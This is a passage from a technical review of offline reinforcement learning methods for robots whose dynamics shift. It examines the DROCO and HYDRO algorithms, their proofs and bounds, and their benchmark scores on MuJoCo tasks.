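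This happens naturally in robot data, where the same state hardly ever occurs twice. If only recorded actions count as supported, each state then usually has just one. The simplest fix is to assume that $V_Q$ itself is Lipschitz. A more concrete condition would require the supported actions to change gradually between states. For every supported action in one state, any neighbouring state would have to support an action whose distance from it is at most $L$ times the distance between the states. If $Q$ is also $K_a$-Lipschitz in the action, $V_Q$ is Lipschitz with constant $K+K_aL$. With $K=10$, $K_a=5$ and $L=1$, the constant is 15, and the gap of 99 becomes 148.5.

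The original step would be correct if the behaviour policy gave every action nonzero probability, as a Gaussian policy does. But the maximum in $V_Q$ would then range over all actions, so the operator would no longer protect against unfamiliar ones.

Support also matters when different policies produced the two datasets, because using each dataset's own policy in its update can break the upper bound. Qiao and colleagues assume a shared behaviour policy, describe this as a matter of notation, and say that using separate policies would not affect the analysis. But if the source policy supports an action worth 10 near the next state and the target policy supports only one worth 2, the source update can use 10 even after its worst-case search, while the benchmark uses 2. Using the support of the merged data for both updates restores the bound, and the benchmark then becomes the best target policy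 that uses actions from either dataset.

### States learned from target data

The most serious gap in the test-time proof arises because DROCO applies its worst-case update only to source data. The proof starts by treating $\hat V$ as the result of that update at every state. But where the value comes from target data, the operator gives the expected value under the target dynamics, which does not account for wear.

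Suppose only the target data contain the bold step, while the source data contain the careful one from the same state. The learned values are 0.8 for the bold step and 0.72 for the careful one, so the policy takes the bold step. Wear then adds 0.05 to the lean, and the step earns 0.7, which is less than the learned 0.8 that Proposition 4.5 guarantees and less than the careful step would have earned. Using the largest displacement instead of the average does not help, since wear moves the next state by only 0.05.

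The mixture of updates also biases the choice between actions, because it penalizes uncertainty for actions from source data but not for equally risky actions from target data. If both datasets contain the bold step equally often, its fitted value is 0.75, which is still higher than the careful step's value. This optimistic value propagates to earlier states, even if their own updates come from source data.

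Because the error enters only through target updates, the guarantee has a natural correction. Let $w$ be the weight of the target update in the fitted value of each action that the policy takes, averaged over its discounted path in the deployment environment. If $\hat V$ is $K$-Lipschitz, the other conditions hold, and changes move every next state by at most $c$, then

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{per}}(s_0)\ge\hat V(s_0)-\frac{\gamma cK}{1-\gamma}\,w$$

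At $w=0$ this is the original guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$, $c=0.05$ and $K=10$, the policy's return may fall short of its estimate by as much as 49.5 at $w=1$ and 24.75 at $w=0.5$. The train-time bound is unaffected, since the standard update on target data is exact when the target is unchanged.

A full repair would also apply the worst-case update to target data, but with radius $c$ instead of $\epsilon$, because the radius there only has to cover later changes, not the mismatch with the source. In the lean example, a radius of 0.05 around the target's 0.6 gives the bold step a value of 0.7, the same as the source update with a radius of 0.1. The policy then takes the careful step whichever dataset the bold step comes from. Compared with the bold step, this loses 0.08 on an unchanged robot and gains 0.02 on the worn one.

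Qiao and colleagues argue that applying the worst-case update to target data as well is unnecessary, because their propositions already guarantee both kinds of robustness when only source data receive it. This argument is circular for test-time robustness, because the proof of Proposition 4.5 assumes a worst-case update at the states that the operator exempts. They also claim that DROCO's value penalty and Huber loss improve robustness even where the coverage condition fails, which has to be tested experimentally.

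Their concern about performance is better founded. Target data are the only direct evidence about the system that the policy will control, and more caution with these data would lower the clean score, as it does in the lean example. They also argue that target data are too scarce for the worst-case update to add much robustness. Scarcity does limit how many states the update could protect, but the loss gives the small target dataset as much total weight as the large source dataset, so its unprotected values can strongly influence the policy. An experiment could test whether exempting target data from the update is worth the lost protection, by training DROCO with a small radius on these data and comparing its clean score and degradation with those of the original.

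## The DROCO algorithm and its test results

In the theory behind DROCO, an update on source data uses the lowest-value state within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the recorded next state. The algorithm instead trains seven models of the target robot and uses the lowest value among the next states they predict. Qiao and colleagues made this change to avoid the excessive caution that a large $\epsilon$ can cause. They also added a coefficient that weights the lowest value. In half of their 32 main tasks, this weight is only a tenth, so the algorithm they tested is often much less cautious than the update in their proofs.

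### How DROCO trains a policy

1. Fit seven neural networks to the target data alone. Given a state and action, each network predicts a Gaussian distribution of next states.
2. At each training step, draw 128 source transitions and 128 target transitions.
3. Update $V$ on both batches with IQL's expectile loss, at $\tau=0.7$.
4. For each source state and action, draw one next state $\hat s_i$ from each model and compute the value penalty

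$$u=V(s')-\min_{i}V(\hat s_i)$$

5. Train $Q$ towards $r+\gamma\big[V(s')-\beta u\big]$ on source data, using a Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. On target data, train $Q$ towards the ordinary target $r+\gamma V(s')$ with squared error.
6. Train the policy on both batches with IQL's weighted imitation.

DROCO repeats steps 2 to 6 a million times. A run took 7 hours 26 minutes, compared with 5 hours 24 minutes for plain IQL and 9 hours 17 minutes for OTDF. Most of the extra time over IQL goes into fitting the seven models, which later runs can reuse.

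As in MICRO, the bracket in step 5 is a mixture, $(1-\beta)V(s')+\beta\min_i V(\hat s_i)$. Here it combines the source robot's outcome with the worst outcome predicted for the target robot:

| Value of the source next state | Lowest predicted value | Penalty $u$ | Value used at $\beta=0.1$ | At $\beta=1$ | At $\beta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 9.7 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 7 | −2 | 5.2 | 7 | 7.4 |

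In the second row the penalty is negative, so subtracting it raises the value. This makes sense if the models are right, because even their worst prediction leaves the target robot better off than the source robot, which may have a jammed joint. But a coefficient above 1, which Qiao and colleagues intend as extra caution, raises the value further in this case.

When $\beta=1$, the Bellman target does not use the source next state. The source data supply the state, action and reward, and the target models supply the rest. The models must therefore be accurate for source actions that the target data may not cover, a weakness they share with TABB's predictor.

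DROCO keeps the source robot's reward uncorrected, whereas TABB predicts the target's reward as well as its next state. Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2026), who present *RIFT*, a later method for the same setting, note that one scoring rule can give different rewards for the same state and action when the dynamics differ. A walking robot, for example, earns most of its reward by moving forward, and how far it moves depends on its dynamics.

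DROCO's published pseudocode differs from these formulas in two ways. It subtracts $\beta u$ after applying the discount, which changes the first row's target by only 0.03 at $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. It also halves the weight of the source loss, so target data count twice as much as source data when errors are small, whereas they count equally in the main text's formula.

### One coefficient for two kinds of error

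Write $\bar V$ for the average value of the seven predicted states. The penalty then has two parts:

$$u=\underbrace{V(s')-\bar V}_{\text{source error}}+\underbrace{\bar V-\min_i V(\hat s_i)}_{\text{margin of caution}}$$

The source error is the gap between what happened to the source robot and what the models predict for the target robot. Qiao and colleagues note that an earlier method, VGDF, already used this gap. DROCO uses the minimum instead of the average, which adds the margin of caution meant to protect against changes after training.

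$\beta$ multiplies both the correction and the caution, so lowering it to reduce the caution also reduces the correction. Suppose the source next state is worth 10, the average prediction is 8 and the lowest is 7. At $\beta=0.1$, DROCO uses 9.7, although its own models estimate the target value at 8. $\beta$ must be at least two thirds to bring the value down to 8. With separate coefficients, a designer could remove the whole source error and choose the amount of caution independently.

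The lean example from the previous section shows what this means for the choice of action. The bold step is worth 0.9 on the source robot, 0.8 on the target robot and 0.7 on a worn robot whose lean is 0.05 greater. A careful step is always worth 0.72. Suppose the seven models predict the target's lean correctly on average, with a standard deviation $s$. The worst of seven normal draws lies on average 1.35 standard deviations from the mean, which gives the bold step these average learned values:

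| Spread of predictions, $s$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The policy chooses the careful step only in the 0.66 case, because only that value is below the careful step's 0.72. At $\beta=0.1$, the learned value is too high even for the unworn robot.

More target data would usually move DROCO from the upper row to the lower one. The models would agree more closely, and each would predict a narrower range of next states because the simulator is nearly deterministic. A worn joint would still add 0.05 to the lean. DROCO therefore becomes less cautious as data accumulate even though the wear is unchanged, a weakness it shares with RRPI and MICRO.

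Qiao and colleagues attribute fragility to overfitting to scarce data. Model disagreement fits this explanation because it makes DROCO most cautious when target data are scarce. But in their tests, DROCO became more robust to min-Q perturbations with more target data, even though its models probably disagreed less. This suggests that caution isn't the main source of its robustness. The extra data must have had some other benefit, perhaps better coverage of unusual states, that outweighed the loss of caution.

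### How much overestimation Proposition 4.6 allows

The train-time proof needs the search for the worst state to include every state that the target could reach. Seven predictions can't guarantee that, so the lowest predicted value may still be too high. Proposition 4.6 bounds the excess. If the total variation distance between each model and the target dynamics is at most $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, and there are $N$ models, then

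$$\min_i V(\hat s_i)\le\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{tar}}}[V(s')]+\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^N\big)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.05$, $N=7$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the last term is $(1-0.9^7)\times100$, or about 52. That is more than half the maximum possible value of 100, so Qiao and colleagues' description of this as "limited overestimation" is generous.

The bound is so loose because the proof calculates the chance that at least one of the seven predicted states could never occur in the target, and assumes the maximum value in that case. But a single overvalued prediction does no harm, since it doesn't affect the minimum. The bound also gets worse as models are added, from 19 with two models to 65 with ten, even though an extra prediction can only lower the minimum.

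A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. The minimum is never higher than the first model's prediction, and a model within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the target can overstate the expected value by at most $\varepsilon$ times the range of possible values. With rewards between 0 and 1, this gives a bound of 5 instead of 52, however many models there are. It holds on average over the models' random draws. The original bound can also hold only on average, because all seven draws could happen to be high.

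Neither bound applies to MuJoCo's robots. A deterministic robot has only one possible next state, and a Gaussian model gives any single state a probability of zero. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1, even if the model's predictions are almost exact. It would be better to measure the model's error as a distance between states. If $V$ is $K$-Lipschitz and a model's predictions miss the true next state by $d$ on average, the lowest predicted value is at most $Kd$ too high on average. For $K=10$ and $d=0.05$, this limit is 0.5.

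All these figures are for one Bellman update at $\beta=1$, and errors can build up over many updates. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition's assumption is hard to satisfy, because models trained on little target data tend to overfit. They introduced the adjustable coefficient and the Huber loss to handle the remaining errors.

### The Huber loss

For an error $x$ between the estimate and the Bellman target, the Huber loss is

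$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12x^2 & \text{if } |x|<\delta\\ \delta\big(|x|-\tfrac12\delta\big) & \text{if } |x|\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

The Huber loss equals half the squared error for errors up to a threshold $\delta$. Beyond $\delta$ it grows linearly, so an error of 50 has no more influence on the gradient than an error of $\delta$. With $\delta=10$, an error of 50 gives a loss of 450 instead of 1,250. A source transition with a very inaccurate Bellman target therefore distorts the value estimate less.

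The Huber loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so it isn't inherently cautious. Suppose a source action leads to a state worth 100 nine times in ten and to a fall worth 0 otherwise. Squared error gives the correct average of 90, but a Huber loss with $\delta=10$ gives 98.9 because it limits the influence of the rare falls. This bias is smaller in a nearly deterministic simulator. It also shrinks as $\delta$ grows, and Qiao and colleagues used 30 or 50 in 25 of their 32 tasks. On a real machine that occasionally slips, the loss could make value estimates understate a danger recorded in the data.

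### Scores in the unaltered target

The main tests cover four robots and four data qualities, which makes 16 tasks for each kind of source robot. The source and target data in each task have the same quality. The totals are clean scores, averaged over five training runs per task:

| Method | Source robots with restricted joints | Source robots with altered shapes |
|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 1105.2 | 1166.4 |
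| OTDF | 969.8 | 1025.1 |
| IGDF | 964.3 | 1012.7 |
| Plain IQL on merged data | 925.4 | 981.6 |
| DARA | 923.0 | 981.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning on merged data | 789.9 | 802.7 |
| BOSA | 774.5 | 702.9 |

DROCO leads OTDF by about 14% in both columns, or between 8 and 9 points per task. Half of that lead comes from Walker2d when joints are restricted, but it is spread more evenly across the robots when their shapes are altered.

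Qiao and colleagues state that DROCO had the best score in nine of the 16 tasks in each set. Their figures bear this out for restricted joints, but for altered shapes they show seven wins and a tie with plain IQL. DROCO lost these tasks:

| Task | Restricted joints: DROCO and the best method | Altered shapes: DROCO and the best method |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | won | 27.9, DARA 28.9 |
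| HalfCheetah expert | 67.4, BOSA 84.3 | won |
| Hopper medium | 55.4, BOSA 71.4 | 56.3, IQL 56.4 |
| Hopper medium-replay | won | 51.6, IGDF 54.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 54.0, OTDF 58.1 | won |
| Hopper expert | 89.3, OTDF 97.0 | 92.5, OTDF 113.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 78.5, IQL 95.4 | won |
| Walker2d expert | won | 104.5, IGDF 108.3 |
| Ant medium | 92.7, DARA 98.9 | 94.5, DARA 96.4 |
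| Ant medium-replay | 44.8, IGDF 58.2 | 66.9, OTDF 69.6 |
| Ant expert | won | 120.0, IGDF 126.8 |

For restricted joints, Qiao and colleagues attribute the losses to DROCO's trade-off between performance and robustness. That is doubtful for HalfCheetah expert, Hopper medium and Ant medium, where they set $\beta$ to 0.1, which made DROCO only slightly cautious. A more consistent pattern is that DROCO's advantage over OTDF disappears on expert data. Over the four expert tasks, OTDF totalled 387.1 and DROCO 382.7 with restricted joints, while OTDF totalled 401.9 and DROCO 396.2 with altered shapes.

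DROCO's theory assumes that the same behaviour policy produced the source and target datasets. To test whether this matters, Qiao and colleagues paired medium source data with expert target data, and the reverse, using joint-restricted sources. DROCO averaged 80.3 over these eight mismatched pairs, compared with 71.2 for OTDF and 66.6 for plain IQL, and scored highest in six. Breaking the assumption therefore caused no obvious problem in these tests.

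### Scores on altered robots

To test robustness after training, Qiao and colleagues ran DROCO, IGDF and OTDF policies on robots with restricted joints or altered shapes, and under the min-Q perturbation described earlier. Every one of these tests used expert data. The table converts the reported percentages into scores, using each method's clean score:

| Policy and perturbation | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
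|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, unaltered | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| HalfCheetah, easy joint restriction | 54.4 (−19.3%) | below 39.8 (over −50%) | below 23.8 (over −50%) |
| HalfCheetah, easy change of shape | 39.0 (−42.1%) | 29.9 (−62.4%) | 10.0 (−78.9%) |
| HalfCheetah, min-Q at scale 0.2 | 41.9 (−37.9%) | 21.0 (−73.6%) | 7.6 (−84.0%) |
| Walker2d, unaltered | 106.0 | 98.9 | 93.7 |
| Walker2d, min-Q at scale 0.2 | 81.2 (−23.4%) | 43.6 (−55.9%) | 23.1 (−75.3%) |

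On HalfCheetah, DROCO scores 12 points lower than OTDF without perturbations but higher under every perturbation in the table. Its smaller percentage losses are therefore not explained by its lower clean score. The losses are still large, since an easy change of shape lowers DROCO's score by more than 28 points.

For Walker2d with restricted joints or an altered shape, Qiao and colleagues plot curves but give no numerical results. They report that DROCO was also more robust than both baselines in these tests and on Hopper and Ant when the source robots had an altered shape.

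The min-Q test suits DROCO particularly well because DROCO trains on the lowest value among several possible next states, and the test moves the robot to a low-valued state nearby. Qiao and colleagues also do not say whose value function picks that state. If the attack on each policy uses that policy's own value estimates, a method with poor estimates faces a weaker attack, which makes the comparison uneven.

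### Which component makes the difference

In both tasks in the table, $\beta$ was 0.1, so the Bellman target on source data gave 90% of the weight to the source robot's next state and 10% to the worst prediction for the target robot. Such a small penalty seems unlikely to account for most of a 30-point difference in loss.

An ablation supports this doubt. Qiao and colleagues compared the tuned coefficient, which they call "dynamic" although it stays constant during training, with a fixed $\beta$ of 1. The fixed penalty gave slightly lower clean scores and slightly better robustness, as the theory predicts. The tuned coefficient was 0.1 for the Hopper and Walker2d policies in this comparison, so a tenfold larger penalty improved robustness only marginally, while the gap between DROCO and the two baselines was wide at either setting.

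In that ablation, the fixed penalty beat the tuned one on Ant expert data with an altered source shape, but the paper lists the tuned coefficient for that task as 1.0. If that listing is correct, both versions were the same algorithm, and the difference between their scores shows how much scores vary by chance.

The Huber loss may matter more, since replacing it with squared error lowered the clean score on six of eight medium-expert tasks and weakened robustness under all three kinds of perturbation. Qiao and colleagues don't explain why a loss that limits the influence of outliers should help when a joint seizes. The loss might prevent a few extreme Bellman targets from distorting $Q$ in neighbouring states, which an altered robot is more likely to visit.

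DROCO may also be more robust because it keeps all the source data, whereas IGDF and OTDF filter it and may discard recordings of how an altered robot moves. Plain IQL trained on the merged data also keeps everything, and it is essentially the same algorithm as DROCO with $\beta=0$ and an unlimited $\delta$. The perturbation tests don't include plain IQL, so they can't show whether DROCO's robustness comes from its penalty and loss or just from not filtering.

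The number of models made little difference to clean scores. Over eight tasks, DROCO averaged 73.2 with three models, 74.7 with five, 74.4 with seven and 73.9 with nine. If predictions follow a normal distribution, going from three models to nine widens the average gap between the mean and the lowest prediction by about 75%. Yet even on HalfCheetah expert data with $\beta=1.2$, scores ranged only from 75.6 to 79.2. This suggests the models' predictions were close together in value, which would also explain why a larger $\beta$ adds so little protection.

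Clean scores depended on $\beta$ in some tasks. On medium data with restricted joints, Hopper did best at 0.1 and Walker2d at 1. In further tests on Walker2d and Ant, a $\beta$ of 1.2 led to underestimated values and worse policies. Qiao and colleagues recommend starting at or below 1, because taking the minimum causes underestimation more often than overestimation. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports severe underestimation of Q values in RAMBO, which also plans for a worst-case model.

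### Corrupted observations and rewards

Qiao and colleagues also corrupted 30% of the source transitions on eight HalfCheetah and Hopper tasks. In one test they added noise of up to one standard deviation to the recorded states. In the other they replaced the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1. The averages are:

| Method | Clean data | Corrupted states | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
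| DROCO | 74.4 | 41.7 | 70.9 |
| OTDF | 70.4 | 35.6 | 63.9 |
| Plain IQL on merged data | 52.5 | 31.8 | 49.9 |
| IGDF | 49.9 | 28.9 | 46.5 |

Corrupted states lowered DROCO's average score by 44%. Normalizing the observations raised it from 41.7 to 48.7, still well below the score on clean data.

Random rewards did surprisingly little harm to any method. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the reason is the "survival instinct" of offline learning, which keeps a pessimistic policy close to its data. This explanation could apply here, since all eight tasks use expert or medium-expert data, and a policy that only imitated such data would do fairly well.

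A simpler explanation than the survival instinct may be enough. The random rewards average zero and don't depend on the action, so replacing 30% of the source rewards with them turns an expected reward of $r$ into $0.7r$, plus noise that averages out over many transitions. Shrinking all the expected source rewards by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of source actions, so a learner needs no pessimism to choose well. The target rewards also stayed correct. Reversing the sign of every reward would be a much harder test of the survival instinct.

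The experiment gives little support to the claim that DROCO's penalty and Huber loss protect against wrong rewards. DROCO ended with a higher average score than plain IQL, which has neither component, because its score was already higher at the start. DROCO's average score fell by 4.7% and IQL's by 5.0%.

### Limits of the test design

Some of the test perturbations resemble the differences between source and target. The training data for the HalfCheetah policy in the perturbation table included a million source transitions from a robot with a restricted joint, and the policy was more robust to restricted joints than to an altered shape. Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of altered shapes in the source data. If they are right, part of DROCO's robustness to joint restrictions comes from training on a similar fault, and it might not extend to a new kind of fault. Alternatively,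 the easy change of shape may be more severe than the joint restriction. Training on each kind of source robot and testing on both kinds of alteration would help to separate these explanations.

The comparison includes no method designed for robustness after training. IGDF and OTDF only correct source data, so beating them doesn't show that DROCO is a good robust method. RFQI, RORL and MICRO were available before DROCO and could have been trained on the same target data or on the merged data.

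Qiao and colleagues also chose $\beta$ and $\delta$ separately for each task, from four values of each. The full $\beta=1$ penalty was the best choice in only five of the 32 tasks. Their sweeps compare scores in the target simulator, which someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't measure. If they tried all 16 combinations, luck could have raised the reported scores. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and five runs per setting, the best of 16 equally good settings would look about 4 points better than it is, which is about half of DROCO's lead of 8 to 9 points over OTDF. Using a single setting for all the tasks, or a rule for choosing $\beta$ from the dataset, would make the result more convincing.

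All the tests use simulated walking robots with a fixed alteration. None covers gradual wear, although the paper's motivating example is a robot arm that wears out.

Later work has not filled these gaps, and no independent rerun of DROCO seems to have appeared by December 2026. Won and colleagues cite DROCO but leave it out of their tests, which compare RIFT with plain IQL and six other methods. RIFT learns how high-reward source transitions differ from low-reward ones, then applies the same change to target transitions to generate extra data. With 5,000 target transitions, RIFT's total score over 24 tasks was 1,318.7, compared with 1,045.3 for STC, the strongest baseline. STC corrects source transitions before using them. Both totals are clean scores. DROCO's performance with so little target data remains unknown. The V2A paper, by Qiao and colleagues, compares the features of its method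 with those of IGDF, OTDF and DVDF, but not DROCO.

Liu and Long's TABB provides some indirect evidence because, like DROCO, it fine-tunes a predictor on target data, uses a Huber loss for $Q$ and extracts the policy with IQL. Its good clean scores suggest that this combination works beyond one research group's code, but they provide no evidence about wear.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), a study of offline imitation learning, gives an example of a broader test. Its perturbations include weakened motors, stiffer or restricted joints, altered gravity and softer ground. It also compares its methods with two robust imitation methods, DRBC and BE-DROIL, on a walking robot with altered body mass. BE-DROIL matched or slightly beat a non-robust method that can infer many tasks only at the higher levels of perturbation. Testing DROCO against RFQI or MICRO over a similar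 range of faults could show whether its advantage depends on the kind and severity of the fault.

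## HYDRO: adding a simulator to scarce robust training data

Robust training from one dataset can perform much worse when the dataset is small. Le Pham Van and colleagues trained RFQI, which plans for the worst case over a total-variation set, on D4RL's medium HalfCheetah data, then tested it while varying the stiffness of the robot's front joints. The average return over the altered robots fell from 5,332 with all one million transitions to 4,016 with a tenth of them, and the return varied about four times as much. Their method, HYDRO, tries to recover the lost performance by using an imperfect simulator that the learner can run freely.

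The same cut in data did not always lower RFQI's average return. Among five similar tests, the average fell from 2,871 to 2,056 on Walker2d with altered foot joints but rose slightly, from 1,316 to 1,374, on Hopper under altered gravity. These averages combine mild and severe alterations, so a lower average could just mean that the policy is weaker on every robot. However, Le Pham Van and colleagues report that the small-data policies' returns also dropped notably as the alterations grew.

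### Judging the simulator against the worst case

Earlier methods check whether a simulator behaves like the target. H2O, the main example, applies conservative Q-learning to recorded and simulated data together. As *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) explains, H2O multiplies the squared error of each simulated transition by $P_{\text{tar}}(s'\mid s,a)/P_{\text{src}}(s'\mid s,a)$, which it estimates with two classifiers, much as DARA does.

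Suppose the long stride succeeds half the time in the simulator and 80% of the time in the target. H2O weights simulated successes by 1.6 and falls by 0.4, which raises the stride's average value from 5 to 8, the correct average for the target. But a robust learner with radius 0.3 needs the worst-case value, which is 5, the same as the simulator's average before the correction.

HYDRO therefore compares the simulator with the worst dynamics in the uncertainty set around $\hat P$, a model of the target learned from the recordings:

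$$\Lambda(s,a)=\Big|\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{src}}}[V(s')]-\inf_{P\in\mathcal{U}_\sigma(\hat P)}\mathbb{E}_P[V(s')]\Big|$$

This gap is 0 for the simulator in the example and 3 for an exact copy of the target.

HYDRO penalizes a simulator that exactly copies the target because it applies the ordinary Bellman update to simulator data and the robust update to target data, the reverse of DROCO. With an exact copy, the ordinary update gives the long stride a value of 8, which is 3 above its worst-case value. If HYDRO applied the robust update to simulator data too, an exact copy would be ideal, and the usual comparison between simulator and target would be correct. HYDRO's design therefore requires the worst-case gap, but not every robust method that uses a simulator does.

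### The performance bound

Write $J_\sigma(\pi)$ for a policy's worst-case return over the set around the true target. Le Pham Van and colleagues prove that

$$J_\sigma(\pi)\ge J_{\text{src}}(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{worst}}[A]-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}[\Lambda]$$

Here $A$ is the total variation distance between the worst dynamics around the true target and the worst dynamics around $\hat P$. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{worst}}$ averages over the states and actions that the policy visits under the worst dynamics around $\hat P$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}$ averages over those it visits in the simulator. In $\Lambda$, $V$ is the policy's worst-case value function for the set around $\hat P$.

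The proof first replaces the true target with the learned model $\hat P$, which introduces the term in $A$. It then replaces the worst dynamics around $\hat P$ with the simulator, which introduces the term in $\Lambda$. Both steps change the dynamics one time step at a time, as in MOPO's proof.

HYDRO is meant to reduce $\Lambda$ and relies on RFQI's pessimism to handle $A$. But $A$ is multiplied by a very large factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, an average $A$ of only 0.005 makes this term 99 $r_{\max}$, almost the largest possible return when rewards are never negative. Pessimism can steer the policy towards states where $\hat P$ is accurate, but it cannot improve $\hat P$ itself.

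The bound also gives little information about states the simulator never visits. Suppose an altered robot often lands in a crouch the simulated robot never reaches. The crouch contributes nothing to the average of $\Lambda$, so the average can be zero even if the policy cannot stand up from a crouch. HYDRO also assumes RFQI's fail state. Under this assumption, the worst case already covers the crouch if the altered robot's dynamics lie in the set, but the policy may do no better than its worst-case return.

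In MuJoCo, the altered robot's dynamics usually lie outside HYDRO's uncertainty set. The set's total variation radius is 0.3 for HalfCheetah and 0.7 for Walker2d and Hopper, but any change in a deterministic next state is a total variation distance of 1.

A second theorem concerns the learned values. Let $\kappa$ be the weight of the target data in training. After $K$ updates from $Q_0=0$, the largest error is at most

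$$\frac{\gamma^K r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}\big(\kappa\xi+(1-\kappa)\zeta\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the largest error from RFQI's approximate dual function, and $\zeta$ is the largest difference between an ordinary update in the simulator and the exact robust update. The theorem assumes that both datasets contain each state and action equally often. Le Pham Van and colleagues note that this is easy to arrange, because a simulator lets the user choose where each transition starts. But simulator data that match the target data in this way add no new states or actions.

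The theorem also assumes exact averages over next states, so it has no term for scarce target data. Whenever $\xi$ is smaller than $\zeta$, the bound is tightest at $\kappa=1$, which means not using the simulator. The theorem limits the harm a simulator can do but does not show that a simulator helps.

### Filtering and priority sampling

HYDRO builds on RFQI and works as follows:

1. Fit seven Gaussian models to the target data, as in DROCO.
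2. After every 1,000 training updates, run the simulator for 2,000 steps. Discard transitions whose state and action make the models disagree too much, and store the rest.
3. Draw a batch of target transitions uniformly and a batch of stored simulator transitions in proportion to the priority $1/(1+\hat\Lambda)$, where $\hat\Lambda$ is an estimate of the gap.
4. Train RFQI's dual function $g$ on the target data and on simulated states and actions, with next states for the latter drawn from the learned models.
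5. Train $Q$ with robust Bellman targets on target data and ordinary ones on simulator data, keeping only the top 25%, 50% or 75% of the simulator batch by priority.

The filter in step 2 measures disagreement as the largest squared distance between any two models' mean predictions. Its threshold is a tenth of the largest disagreement on the target data, or a fifteenth for Hopper. Since the threshold depends on a single maximum, one unusual recording could loosen the filter considerably.

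The filter also limits what the simulator can contribute. The models usually disagree most where target data are sparse, which is where simulated data could help most. HYDRO discards transitions on which the models disagree because it cannot reliably estimate their gap, so it mainly adds transitions close to the recordings.

To estimate the gap, HYDRO takes one simulated next state $s'$ and one predicted target state $\hat s$:

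$$\hat\Lambda=\Big|V(s')-\big[\min\big(V(\hat s),g(s,a)\big)-\sigma g(s,a)\big]\Big|$$

The expression in square brackets comes from RFQI's Bellman target. In a deterministic system with the best $g$, it equals $(1-\sigma)V(\hat s)$. If $V(\hat s)=10$ and $\sigma=0.3$, it equals 7. A simulated next state with a value of 10 has a gap of 3 and a priority of 0.25. One with a value of 7 has no gap and a priority of 1, so HYDRO samples it four times as often. Priority sampling therefore favours transitions in which the simulated robot does somewhat worse than the target robot would.

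The estimate can fail when outcomes depend on chance, because it takes the absolute value of a difference between single draws. For the long stride, with $g=10$ and a target model that is exactly right:

| Chance of success in the simulator | True gap | Average estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.60 |

The estimates reverse the correct ranking of the three simulators. Averaging several simulated and predicted outcomes before taking the absolute value would fix this. The problem should be smaller in MuJoCo, where outcomes hardly vary.

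A transition's priority changes how often HYDRO trains on it, but not its Bellman target. If an action occurs only in the simulator data and looks better there than it really is, HYDRO may train on it less often but never lowers its target.

### Scores on altered robots

The target data were 100,000 transitions from each of HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, a tenth of a D4RL medium dataset. The simulators supplied a million transitions from robots with resized body parts. Le Pham Van and colleagues resized a single kind of part in one version, such as HalfCheetah's feet, and several kinds in another. They then tested the policies on robots with altered joint stiffness, motor range or gravity. These changes differed in kind from those in the simulators, so the simulator data did not reveal the test conditions. DROCO's joint-restriction tests lacked this safeguard.

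The table gives raw returns averaged over the alterations. PQL is a non-robust offline method, and the H2O column shows the better of its two results. Except for RFQI in the first column of scores, every method had a tenth of the target data.

| Alteration | RFQI, all data | RFQI | PQL | H2O | HYDRO, one part resized | HYDRO, several parts resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, front joint stiffness | 5,332 | 4,016 | 3,644 | 2,814 | 4,781 | 4,456 |
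| HalfCheetah, back motor range | 4,866 | 4,264 | 3,508 | 2,974 | 4,399 | 4,480 |
| Walker2d, gravity | 3,150 | 3,062 | 2,865 | 1,043 | 3,273 | 3,225 |
| Walker2d, foot joint stiffness | 2,871 | 2,056 | 2,710 | 1,208 | 2,790 | 2,652 |
| Hopper, gravity | 1,316 | 1,374 | 920 | 466 | 1,551 | 1,858 |
| Hopper, leg joint stiffness | 1,804 | 1,769 | 1,823 | 1,187 | 1,814 | 1,933 |

HYDRO beat RFQI trained on the same target data in all 12 comparisons, by up to 36%. In the HalfCheetah front-joint tests, it recovered between a third and three fifths of the performance RFQI lost when trained on less data. On Hopper and on Walker2d under altered gravity, it beat RFQI trained on all the data, so the simulator did more in those cases than make up for the missing data.

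The comparison with PQL is less clear. Although PQL had no simulator and did not account for changed dynamics, it narrowly beat one version of HYDRO on Walker2d's foot joints and the other on Hopper's leg joint. On Walker2d's foot joints, much of HYDRO's gain over RFQI may just make up for a weakness in RFQI.

Le Pham Van and colleagues report that HYDRO's lead over RFQI is statistically significant in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but their p-values look too small. For HalfCheetah's front joints with several parts resized, they report a p-value of $3\times10^{-9}$. Their means and standard deviations, with 30 runs per method, give about 0.05. By the same calculation, seven of the 12 leads are significant at the 5% level. The reported p-values may be too small because the researchers counted tests at each level of stiffness as separate runs.

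### Ablations

Training RFQI on the combined simulator and target data did not improve robustness, and sometimes did worse than training on the 100,000 target transitions alone. Removing either the filter or the priority sampling significantly lowered HYDRO's returns.

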